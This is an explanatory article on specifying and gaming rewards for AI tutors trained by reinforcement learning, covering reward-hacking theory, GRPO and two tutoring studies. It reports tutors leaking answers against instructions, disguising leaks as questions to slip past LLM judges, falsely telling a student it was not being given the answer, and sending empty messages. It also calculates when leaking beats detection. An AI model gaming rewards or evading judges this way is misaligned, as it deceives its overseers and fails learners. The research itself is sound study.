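# Rewards for conversational AI: how outcomes such as learning and satisfaction are specified, and how they are gamed

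## How a conversation becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. Training makes the actions that received high rewards more likely. Developers now use this method to finish training large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The reward is easy to supply for a sum or a piece of code, since a computer can check the answer. It is harder to supply for a conversation, because the purpose often lies outside the text, in what a student now understands or whether a traveller was satisfied with the hotel. The designer has to choose a measurable stand-in for that purpose, called a proxy, and compute the reward from it. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, including habits that do not help the student or the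 traveller.

### The parts of a conversation

In a short example lesson, a student tries to solve 3(x + 4) = 27 and gets x = 7⅔ because she multiplied only the x by 3. Her tutor, a language model, asks what she thinks the brackets are for. She is not sure. The tutor asks her to substitute x = 1 into her version of the left-hand side and then into the original. She gets 7 and 15, sees that the two expressions are not equivalent, multiplies out again and gets x = 5. The tutor then ends the lesson.

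Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, describe tutoring lessons in the terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the conversation so far, including both the tutor's and the student's messages. The *action* is the tutor's entire next message. That message and the student's reply extend the conversation, which becomes the next state. Because a student may answer the same question in different ways, the tutor's message alone does not determine the next state. An *episode* is one complete lesson. The *policy* is the language model, which assigns probabilities to possible next messages, and training changes those probabilities.

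The transcript leaves out what the user hasn't yet said. The student believed that the 3 belonged only to the x before she said so, just as a shopper has a budget before mentioning it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) represents this hidden information as a goal g, which the user holds and the model has to infer. Older speech systems explicitly modelled their own uncertainty, an approach that *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews; the P and O stand for "partially observable". A language-model tutor usually has only the text to go on, and a question is useful because the answer puts a hidden fact into that text.

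### One score at the end, or one for each message

An *outcome reward* is a score given once, at or after the end of the conversation, for what the conversation achieved. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) describes the commercial version, in which the reward stays at zero until a signal such as a purchase or a resolved complaint arrives. A *turn-level reward* is a score for a single message from the agent, such as a point for a well-chosen question.

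Spoken dialogue systems of the 2010s, which looked up restaurants over the telephone, typically combined a reward for success at the end of the call with a small penalty for every turn. *Learning from Real Users* (2015) gives 20 points for a success and subtracts 1 for each turn, to promote speed. Under this formula, giving up after three turns (−3) scored higher than succeeding after twenty-five (−5). Success was also hard to establish, even when researchers paid people to carry out a set task. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a caller who was supposed to get a restaurant's telephone number and address, never asked for the address, and hung up content. The objective check recorded a failure, but the caller considered the call a success. When people called of their own accord, researchers didn't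 know their goals, and the callers were often unwilling to stay on the line to give a rating. An older framework, PARADISE (1997), estimated satisfaction from task completion and measures such as duration, but it also required knowing whether the caller's task was complete.

Large language models introduced another practice, scoring one reply at a time. Annotators usually read a conversation and rank several candidates for the next message. Suppose a user asks about "football" and half of all users mean the American game. A reply that assumes one sport looks complete, while a reply that asks which sport the user means looks like a delay, even though it can lead to the right answer for everybody. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models so often presume an interpretation because annotators never see what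 a clarifying question would have led to. To test this, they changed only what the preference label depended on. Simulated users answered each clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and the preference went to the first reply that led more users to the answer they expected. Ties went to the direct answer, so that needless questions were not rewarded. Across three base models, those trained on these labels scored 4 to 5 per cent higher on a measure of how well their answers covered the different users' intentions.

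Wu and colleagues argue that high scores at every turn do not necessarily add up to a high score for the conversation. For example, a model may draft an introduction and then a conclusion that are each good on their own but leave the user with an incoherent article.

Replacing the annotator with an automatic check does not solve this problem. In *ICPO* (2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in single replies, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They then tested it on problems whose conditions were revealed over several turns. Training made the model more likely to answer before it had all the conditions. Its accuracy in these conversations still rose from 35.4 to 47.2 per cent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better mathematics. When they also removed conditions from some training problems and rewarded the model for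 asking, hedging or declining to answer those, accuracy reached 55.4 per cent. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that clarifying questions remain "scarce in practice".

One remedy is to reward clarifying questions directly. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gave a turn-level reward for correctly formatted clarifying questions that a second language model judged relevant and specific, and no reward for finishing the task. Task success on a set of booking dialogues still rose from about 26 to 46 per cent. However, a policy can also collect such a reward by asking questions whose answers nobody needs. Wu and colleagues found that, even without this reward, a model instructed to be proactive sometimes asked for unnecessary clarification.

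### From scores to a changed model

An algorithm uses the score to adjust the policy. The most common one in this field is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Its predecessor needed a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops that model and instead compares several attempts at the same task.

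Suppose the tutor teaches the earlier problem, 3(x + 4) = 27, to a simulated student four times. The tutor and the student both choose their words partly at random, so the four lessons differ. After each lesson the student tries the problem twice, and the lesson's score is the share of correct attempts. The scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each lesson's *advantage* is its score minus the mean.

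| Lesson | Score | Advantage | Advantage in the original GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.41 |

The algorithm then goes through the tutor's messages token by token (a token is a word or part of one). It makes every token the tutor wrote in lesson 1 somewhat more likely in the same context and every token in lesson 4 somewhat less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can go. Lessons 2 and 3 have no effect. If all four lessons had scored the same, none of them would have had an effect. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues train their tutor this way, with eight lessons per problem. They leave the student's words out of the update because the policy doesn't write them, and they treat all the tutor's messages in a lesson alike.

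This equal treatment is crude because Lesson 4 may have opened with a good question and gone wrong only at the end, yet the update discourages the question as much as the mistake. Over many groups, such errors partly cancel because good questions appear more often in good lessons. Deciding how much each turn contributed is called the credit assignment problem, and several methods address it by dividing the reward more finely.

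The last column of the table comes from a further step in the original algorithm, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here about 0.35. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in this step, which gives extra weight to groups whose scores are close together. With pass-or-fail scores the effect is moderate. In a group of eight that splits seven to one, an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), the division multiplies the advantages by about three, compared with two for an even split. The effect can be much larger with graded scores. If four lessons score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the last gets an advantage of +1.73. That is higher than the advantage of the outright success in the table, even though a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise. The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, uses the plain difference from the mean. It also removes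 a division by response length, which had reduced the penalty on each word of a long wrong answer.

### Where the score comes from

The reward can come from four kinds of source. A *verifiable check* compares something in or after the conversation with a known answer, such as when a program tests whether the student's result equals 5. This takes little computation and is consistent, but it doesn't measure how the student got the result. A *real user* can give a rating, buy something or come back next week. This feedback comes most directly from the people the agent is for, but it is slow to collect, and many users give no rating. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the student, customer or patient. It can take a test after the lesson or rate the conversation in its role, thousands of times a day, but its scores are useful only to the extent that it behaves like real people.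 The fourth source is a model that evaluates the conversation without taking part in it. This may be an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score or accept a conversation, or a *preference model*, trained on human comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer.

Simulated users often also supply the replies that a conversational policy needs during training. Such a policy can't finish an attempt alone, as one that solves equations can. Jiang and colleagues point out that real users are generally unavailable inside the training loop and that faithful simulated users are difficult to build. They instead deploy the agent, record a batch of real conversations, retrain the agent on that batch and deploy it again.

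Many designs combine several sources of reward. In the tutoring system of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, a simulated student attempts the problem after the lesson, a check compares the attempts with the solution, and LLM judges can reject the lesson for giving the answer away. Without the judges, the tutor could earn a high reward by telling the student the answer.

### When the proxy and the goal part ways

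Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of that failure. Informally, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Formally, write J(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

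Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy but worsens the real outcome. For example, suppose π is a tutor that asks questions, after which seven students in ten solve the problem and most of them could solve another like it. Suppose π′ is a tutor that dictates the solution, after which all ten write it down but hardly any could solve another. If the proxy is the share of students who solve the problem, training that moves from π to π′ is doing exactly what the reward specifies. People also use the term "reward hacking" for the milder case in which the proxy rises but performance on the real goal doesn't change.

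Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes harmless. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot has three equally important rooms to clean. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms in total. A reward for cleaning only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. These safe cases disappear once the set of possible policies includes all those that choose at random with any probabilities, as language models do. Over that set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. For any other proxy, the result shows only that there is some pair of policies where the one with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward, and training may never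 come near such a pair.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think the condition too strict for practical use and start from how designers pick a proxy. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and chooses a quantity that goes along with the goal there. Average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short journeys when people drive as they usually do. Similarly, solving the problem is a fair sign of understanding among students of ordinary tutors, who seldom dictate the answer. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under a *base policy*, the policy before optimisation. Reward hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The correlation is an average over situations the base policy visits, so it barely constrains how the two rewards relate in other situations. Lessons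 in which the tutor dictates everything are rare at first and hardly affect the correlation. They also score very well on the proxy, so optimisation makes them common, and the original correlation no longer describes the lessons being taught.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured this kind of decline for single replies. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large preference model, the "gold" model, played the part of the humans. Its choices between pairs of replies served to train smaller proxy models, and the experimenters then optimised against the proxies while watching the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For the simplest method, generating many replies and keeping the one the proxy likes best, the gain in gold score followed

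R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from where it began, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it has all gone, and beyond it the optimised model is worse than the one it started from. Under reinforcement learning the curve had a different formula and the same rise and fall. This is *overoptimisation*, and larger proxies and more data softened it.

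In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how much additional data helps. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of whichever was smaller, the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40 per cent. Letting the policy diverge faster than that logarithm grows risks overoptimisation.

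Both experiments scored isolated replies. In a conversation, a policy has more room to game its reward because its messages also influence what the user writes next. The usual safeguard penalises a policy according to how far its choice of words departs from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the penalty should instead measure changes in the situations the policy reaches. Their version prevented hacking better in four test settings, including traffic control and a language model trained on human preferences. In a tutoring conversation, those situations would include the student's replies.

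## Rewarding a tutor when the student solves the problem

Nobody can observe comprehension directly, so its proxy has to be something the student says or writes. A correct answer is the weakest evidence of understanding during a lesson and just after it, when the student can still repeat the tutor's words. *UCO* (2025), which proposes a training method for tutors, points out that a student may answer correctly by guessing or by repeating what the tutor revealed, and that a reward for correctness alone does not separate these cases from understanding. The tutor controls only the second of these, since it decides what to reveal.

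### Predicting the next answer

The earliest available test of a tutor's message is the student's next message. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to make that next message correct. They could not get enough students for the training, so they used a predictor called LLMKT, a language model built for *knowledge tracing*, which means estimating from a student's past answers which skills she has mastered. LLMKT reads the dialogue up to the tutor's latest message and gives the probability that the student will answer correctly. On unseen dialogues it had an AUC of 0.76, which means that, given one turn the student got right and one she got wrong, it gave the higher probability to the right one about three times in four.

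A tutor could raise this probability by oversimplifying, so the score has a second part. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked each message against a rubric that covers accuracy, progress, locating the mistake, hinting, encouragement and withholding the final answer, and then gave an overall mark out of ten. If y is the predicted chance of a correct reply and r is the mark rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the message scores

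s = w·y + (1 − w)·r,

with the weight w normally set to 0.5.

This is a turn-level reward, and the training needed no live conversations. At each point in a set of recorded lessons, Scarlatos and colleagues gathered several candidates for the tutor's next message, one from the original human tutor and the rest from language models. They made training pairs from candidates whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4o's messages, then trained it on 9,662 pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the higher-scoring message in each pair more likely relative to the other.

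Messages from the trained tutor, a small model, had an average predicted chance of a correct reply of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o prompted with the same criteria and 0.45 for the human tutors. On the rubric, the trained tutor scored 9.37 and GPT-4o 9.40. The instruments behind both measures also supplied the training scores, so these results show that the optimisation worked but are weak evidence about how students would do. In a small independent check, two volunteers compared messages at 50 points in the dialogues and ranked the trained tutor's as the most likely to bring a correct reply. However, the correlation between the two volunteers' rankings was only 0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Their average correlation with LLMKT was 0.08.

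Scarlatos and colleagues found that their tutor raised the predictions mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. In one example, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has mistaken Chloe's takings for her profit. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks the student to recalculate the total, and LLMKT predicts a 0.59 chance of a correct reply. The trained tutor instead asks "how much is $50 divided by 2?", and the prediction rises to 0.84. The researchers judge most of these tasks to be more than simple arithmetic, and splitting a problem into steps is ordinary teaching. Still, a student can halve 50 without seeing why the cost matters, and y does not measure how much of the problem the question leaves to the student. The rubric's item on withholding does little to prevent this because it concerns only the final answer.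 GPT-4o and the trained tutor each satisfied it 99 per cent of the time.

### Testing the student after the lesson

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues at ETH Zurich reward a tutor according to whether the student can solve the whole problem at the end of the lesson, so easy questions along the way earn nothing by themselves. The tutor is trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two general-purpose models of similar size. Each problem has a single numerical answer, which the student, working alone, gets right between 1 and 60 per cent of the time. On average, the student solves about a quarter of the problems unaided, and the tutor before training solves about two thirds. Half the lessons open with the student's own attempt and half with the tutor. A lesson lasts at most 16 turns, counting both speakers, and the tutor may end it sooner. The tutor is instructed never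 to reveal the answer.

After the lesson the student writes out a full solution K times, with K = 8 and the whole conversation still in view. The share of attempts that reach the right number is the solve rate:

r_sol = (correct final answers) / K.

A larger language model then judges the conversation under two prompts. One prompt concerns answer leakage. It rejects a lesson in which the tutor gives the answer away or solves key steps without involving the student. The other concerns manner, and rejects tutors that lecture, dominate the conversation or slip into another language. The judge answers each prompt twice. If all four verdicts accept the lesson, r_ped is 1, and a single rejection makes it 0. The reward for the lesson is

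r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ.

A lesson's reward is its solve rate, minus a penalty weight λ if the judges reject the lesson. For example, if six of the eight attempts succeed and λ = 0.75, the lesson earns 0.75 if accepted and 0 if rejected. The reward also includes a few minor terms, such as a bonus of 0.1 when the tutor ends the lesson itself. In a *hard* variant, every rejected lesson scores −λ, however well the student did afterwards.

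### What the penalty bought and what it cost

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor at each of several penalty weights and tested them all on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family, which was not used in training, counted the leaks. The last column of the table gives a score for teaching quality from a separate benchmark's model, which was not used in the reward.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Lessons that leaked the answer | Teaching quality |
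|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard variant, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard variant without r_sol | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

When the tutor was not penalised for revealing the answer, training tripled the share of lessons in which it did so, even though it had been instructed not to. The student's solve rate rose from about a quarter to about 60 per cent. That is roughly what a student would reach by mostly copying the tutor, which solved two thirds of the problems alone before training.

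A penalty of 0.75 reduced leaks to about one lesson in nine and lowered the solve rate by 11 points. A penalty of 1.5 halved that leak rate and lowered the solve rate by another four points. But the tutor at λ = 1.0 leaked more than the one at 0.75, and the tutor at 1.25 had the highest solve rate of the three. The table has one figure for each setting and no spread across repeated runs, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

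The last row shows the results for a tutor trained only on the judges' approval. This tutor leaked least of all, but the student improved less than with the untrained tutor. A lesson can evidently satisfy a judge of leakage and manner without helping the student solve the problem. Google's LearnLM 2.0, a commercial model specialised for tutoring, had the best teaching-quality score in the comparison and leaked in 0.9 per cent of lessons, but the solve rate rose by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that it avoids telling even when a student needs more direct help.

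Fine-tuning a tutor on conversations that the judges had accepted did not work either. The resulting tutor leaked in 36 per cent of lessons, more than the model it started from. Its own score on a mathematics test also fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the hard variant. Letting the tutor plan in private before each message had mixed effects. Under the hard variant, planning increased the gain in solve rate from 12.6 to 20.5 points, with slightly more leaking. With λ = 1.5 in the ordinary formula, the solve rate fell and leaking increased.

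The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes these results as a trade-off between immediate solving and sound teaching. The solve rate does fall as teaching improves, but part of that drop probably doesn't reflect a loss of understanding. The solve rate counts copied answers as well as understood ones, so it falls when the tutor stops giving answers away, even if every student understands as much as before. The table doesn't separate copied answers from the rest.

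### When leaking pays

A small calculation shows why some penalty weights work and others don't. Suppose that after honest teaching the student solves the problem half the time, so an honest lesson earns 0.5. After a leak the student always solves it, which earns 1, but the judges detect the leak with probability q and subtract λ when they do. On average a leaking lesson earns 1 − λq. Leaking therefore pays whenever

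1 − λq > 0.5, that is, whenever λq < 0.5.

With λ = 0.75, a tutor that leaks earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 if the judges catch 60 per cent of leaks, which is more than it would earn by teaching honestly. If they catch 90 per cent, it earns 1 − 0.675 = 0.325, which is less. The two strategies earn the same when the judges catch two leaks in three. A designer who sees that the tutor still leaks can raise λ or improve the judges, and both changes have the same effect in the formula.

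The 0.5 on the right is the difference between the average rewards for leaking the answer and for honest teaching, before any penalty, and it varies with the problem. On a hard problem, where honest teaching leads the student to the solution one time in ten, the difference is 0.9. A penalty of 0.75 is then too small even if every leak is caught, because a leak still earns 0.25 while honest teaching earns 0.1 on average. Leaks should therefore persist longest on the problems that students find hardest, and most problems in the ETH training set were hard.

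Judges also wrongly reject some honest lessons. If the share they reject is f, honest teaching earns an expected reward of 0.5 − λf, and leaking earns more whenever λ(q − f) < 0.5. With λ = 0.75, q = 0.9 and f = 0.2, honest teaching earns only slightly more than leaking, 0.35 against 0.325. Requiring four acceptances makes leaks more likely to be caught, but it also makes false alarms more common. If each verdict wrongly rejected 5 per cent of good lessons, independently of the others, nearly one good lesson in five would fail.

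In the hard variant, a detected leak also forfeits the credit for the student's success, so leaking earns 1 − q(1 + λ) on average. At λ = 0.75, the judges need to catch only about 29 per cent of leaks to make leaking unprofitable. The two formulas also behave differently under GRPO when the judges reject all eight lessons on a problem. The ordinary formula subtracts the same λ from every lesson, so the penalty cancels out of the comparison and the update favours whichever lesson gave the student the most correct answers, quite possibly the one that leaked most clearly. In the hard variant, all eight lessons score −λ, so the tutor learns nothing from them. However, an honest lesson rejected by mistake also forfeits the credit for the student's success, which may be one reason for the hard variant's low solve rate.

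### Disguised leaks

The calculation treats the detection rate q as a fixed property of the judges, but q also depends on how the tutor leaks, which training changes. Judges can easily spot a solution written out in full. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with a low penalty also fed students fragments of the answer as questions such as "2+3=?". The student supplies the last number, so the exchange looks like guided work. If judges catch such disguised leaks only 30 per cent of the time, λq is just 0.45 at λ = 1.5, and the tutor still gains by leaking this way. The same penalty makes an open leak, detected 95 per cent of the time, a clear net loss. A higher penalty can thus push a tutor from leaks the judges recognise towards leaks they miss, and the measured leak rate will fall whether the tutor leaks less or only hides its leaks better.

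Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a lesson from the tutor trained at λ = 0.75 as an example of good guidance, but it shows how easily guidance can turn into telling the student what to answer. In the problem, someone meant to press the x² key on a calculator, pressed √x instead and got 9, and the student must work out what the answer should have been. The tutor leads the student to the original number, 81, and then says that the correct answer would have been 81. It adds that "we're not giving the answer away" and asks what the answer should have been. The student repeats 81, and the tutor congratulates it on having worked this out alone. The answer is also wrong, since 81 squared is 6,561.

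*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) reports the same habit during the development of a later tutor and calls it "answer-echo laundering". The paper also tests the released ETH tutor under a stricter definition of telling. A question counts as a leak if it contains the answer or performs the key step, and a lesson counts if the tutor lays out the whole path and leaves only arithmetic. By this standard, the trained tutor gave away the solution in 83 per cent of lessons and the untrained model it came from did so in 93 per cent. The earlier judge had found leaks in only 29.3 per cent of the untrained model's lessons, but the judging model also differed, so the definition may not account for the whole gap. The released tutor's model card, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, does not give the penalty weight either, so it is unclear which row of the table to compare with the 83 per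 cent. Still, the small improvement on the untrained model suggests that training mostly removed the kinds of leak that the judges used in training could recognise.

### Two terms that pull against each other

The student attempts the same problem it has just discussed, with the tutor's messages still visible. A message that states the solution therefore raises r_sol more reliably than any other, but r_ped penalizes it. What the tutor learns depends on whether the gain or the penalty is larger, which varies with the problem, the student, the judges and the form of the leak, so no single λ suits every case. Finding a tolerable one means training several tutors, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues estimate that each takes two days on four processors and costs about $400. Macina and colleagues respond by testing the student on a new problem, without the tutor's messages.

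The same conflict arises in medical teaching. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tutor for simulated hospital ward rounds, in which one instructor guides a group of medical trainees towards a diagnosis. In early experiments the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to announce it early. The trainees then had no reason to inspect the evidence or argue over it. The researchers added separate scores for questioning and for how the tutor runs the discussion, so a tutor that gives away a correct diagnosis scores badly on those. Like the ETH penalty, this fix depends on a judge noticing that the tutor gave the answer away.

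Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained against one simulated student, which may not resemble the range of real learners and their misconceptions, and that they worked only in mathematics. They regard a delayed test of whether the student can apply the method to other problems as the true measure of learning, but their reward includes no such test. No real student took part, so the table's trade-off between solve rate and leaked answers was measured on a language model that could still see the transcript, whereas a child may forget an answer within days.

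## Rewarding a tutor when the student can solve a new problem

The ETH tutor could raise its reward by dictating a solution because the student was tested on the same problem as in the lesson and could still see the tutor's messages. In EDUARDO, a training recipe by Macina and colleagues, the student must instead solve a problem it has not seen, and it cannot look back at anything the tutor wrote. The title of their paper, *The Assistance Dilemma*, is a term from the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven for the difficulty of giving a student enough help to avoid getting stuck without doing the work the student would have learned from.

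Dictated answers are useless on the new test, but using that test alone did not stop the tutors from dictating, so EDUARDO adds two pass-or-fail conditions, or gates, on what the tutor says. The tutors are Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The student is again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not change during training. It has no instruction to act confused, so its mistakes are real. It opens the lesson with its first thoughts or questions. The tutor does not receive the solution and can send up to 11 messages.

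### A different problem and the student's own notes

A near-transfer test uses a new problem with the same solution structure as the one in the lesson. After a lesson on 3(x + 4) = 27, the test might be 5(y + 2) = 45. A student who understands that the number outside the parentheses multiplies both terms can find y = 7, but only having written down x = 5 doesn't help.

To build such pairs, Macina and colleagues started with 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem with different numbers or a different story, then solved its variant in a fresh context without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched. The student attempted the original and the variant 16 times each. The researchers rejected a variant if the student solved it more than 75 per cent of the time, or if the two solve rates differed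 by more than 37.5 percentage points. About 99 per cent of the problems had a valid variant. After a further filter removed pairs that were too hard or too easy, 8,238 training pairs and 433 test pairs remained. In the training pairs, the student solved an average of 28.9 per cent of the originals and 28.0 per cent of the variants.

These checks show that a variant has a consistent answer and a similar difficulty, but not that it needs the same method. A mistake that Gemini makes twice would also pass. Some pairs share intermediate results as well as a method. One original asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant asks the same about 34,034. The first number is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and the second is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, so a student who has written out the first factorisation already has most of the second.

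In the masking step before the test, the program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages unchanged. The placeholders keep the speakers alternating, so the student model still reads an ordinary conversation and any drop in its score comes from losing the tutor's content.

The tutor can still get its own words into those notes by having the student repeat them. If the tutor dictates "multiply both terms by the number outside" and the student writes it down, the sentence remains after masking and helps with the next equation. A repeated answer doesn't help with a new problem, so the masked test removes the reward for giving the student an answer, but the tutor can still be rewarded for dictating a method.

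### From two solve rates to one number

The student's solve rate on the variant before the lesson is p_pre, and its solve rate after the lesson, with the tutor's words hidden, is p_post. Both come from 16 attempts. If the student has improved, the score is the *normalised learning gain*, a measure from physics education:

Δ = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre).

The denominator is the most the student could have improved. A student who solves 4 of 16 before the lesson and 10 of 16 after it goes from 0.25 to 0.625. That is a rise of 0.375 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. A student who goes from 12 of 16 to 14 of 16 also gains 0.5, since the rise is 0.125 out of a possible 0.25. The division keeps easy problems, which leave less room for improvement, from counting less than hard ones.

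If the student has not improved, the score is the plain difference, p_post − p_pre. A fall from 12 correct attempts out of 16 to 8 scores −0.25. Dividing by the room for improvement would give −1, a heavy penalty when the student still solves half the problems.

Because the formula doubles rises but not falls, even a useless lesson can receive a positive reward on average. Suppose a student solves such problems half the time, both before and after the lesson. By chance, some results will be above 8 out of 16 and others below, and doubling the rises makes the average reward about +0.05. Every lesson on that problem receives the same bonus, so it hardly affects the comparison between lessons, but it slightly inflates average gains.

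A discount for length then reduces positive gains. The tutor has a budget T of 150 tokens for each visible message and another of 512 for the private reasoning before it. A message of t tokens that exceeds its budget counts at the rate

d = 1 / (1 + ((t − T)/T)²),

so a visible message of 300 tokens counts half. The discount for the lesson is an average of these rates weighted by tokens, which stops the tutor from hiding a lecture among short remarks. For example, one message of 300 tokens and ten messages of 10 tokens give (300 × 0.5 + 100 × 1)/400 = 0.625. A simple average over the eleven messages would have given 0.95. With private reasoning inside its budget, the gain of 0.5 becomes a reward of about 0.31. Losses are exempt, since a discount would make a harmful lesson score better the longer it went on.

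### The two gates

A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judges each lesson on two questions. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used. A lesson that fails either question scores −0.2, however much the student gained.

The *no-handover gate* enforces the previous section's strict definition of telling, which covers questions that contain the key step, such as "What do you get when you factor out x?" A lesson also fails if the tutor names the key method before the student has attempted anything, but the tutor may name it after an attempt. This timing agrees with the finding, from research on human tutoring reviewed in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), that explanations were most effective after a student had got stuck.

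The *correctness gate* fails a lesson if the tutor says something false, rejects a correct step, or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. It also fails lessons for some behaviour that has little to do with correctness, such as asking the student to repeat what the tutor supplied or never engaging with the problem. Macina and colleagues had seen tutors exploit the reward in both of these ways during development. Some tutors sent messages without content and were rewarded for the gain that the student made unaided.

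In form, this resembles the hard variant of the ETH reward, where a rejected lesson also received a fixed negative score. The difference lies in what the tutor gives up by teaching honestly. Suppose that telling and teaching both bring a gain g, and that the judges reject a share q of the lessons with a leak and a share f of the honest ones. Ignoring length, honest teaching then earns more than leaking by

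(q − f)(g + 0.2).

This is positive whenever the judges reject leaks more often than honest lessons. With g = 0.25, q = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the average reward is 0.205 for an honest lesson and −0.02 for a leaking one. In the example for the ETH reward, leaking was still advantageous at the same detection rate. Macina and colleagues therefore used one setting for every model size, without searching for a penalty weight. But if the judges reject a disguised leak only as often as honest teaching, q equals f and the tutor loses nothing by using it.

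*The Effortless Trap* (2026) discusses an experiment in which AI that gave human students answers harmed their learning. The harm essentially disappeared when the same model withheld answers and offered hints designed by teachers. This supports denying reward to a tutor that hands over solutions, though avoiding harm is a lower standard than teaching well.

### Why the tutor kept telling

Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter tutor four times, once with the full recipe and three times with one element missing, to find out what each element does. They gave every tutor the same masked test on 494 new problems and used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the training reward, to judge the leaks. As an outside measure, they used a preference model to compare the tutor's next message with a human teacher's at 500 points in MathDial, a collection of recorded tutoring dialogues.

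| Training | Gain on the new problem | Lessons that leaked | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without masking | +0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Without the new problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Removing the gates doubled the share of lessons in which the tutor gave the student the solution, but the student's gain barely changed. The simulated student reached about the same score whether it had worked out the method or copied it. A reward based on the gain alone would therefore be about the same for both kinds of lesson.

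The tutor kept telling students the answer because training compares each lesson only with the others on the same problem, here 16 in all. If lessons with a leak score the same on average as lessons without one, they fall above and below the group's mean equally often. The updates for and against leaking then cancel, and the tutor keeps its habit from earlier training. The new test removed the incentive to learn telling, but a tutor that already tells also needs a penalty to stop, so the gates score each detected leak at −0.2.

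It is hard to say how strong the habit was in this model before training. The untrained 4-billion-parameter tutor leaked in 17 per cent of lessons, but 70 per cent of its messages reached the student empty, and so could not leak anything, because its private reasoning had used up the space. The 13 per cent in the table is unreliable for the same reason, since the tutor trained without masking sent 27 per cent of its messages empty and ran out of room in 40 per cent of lessons.

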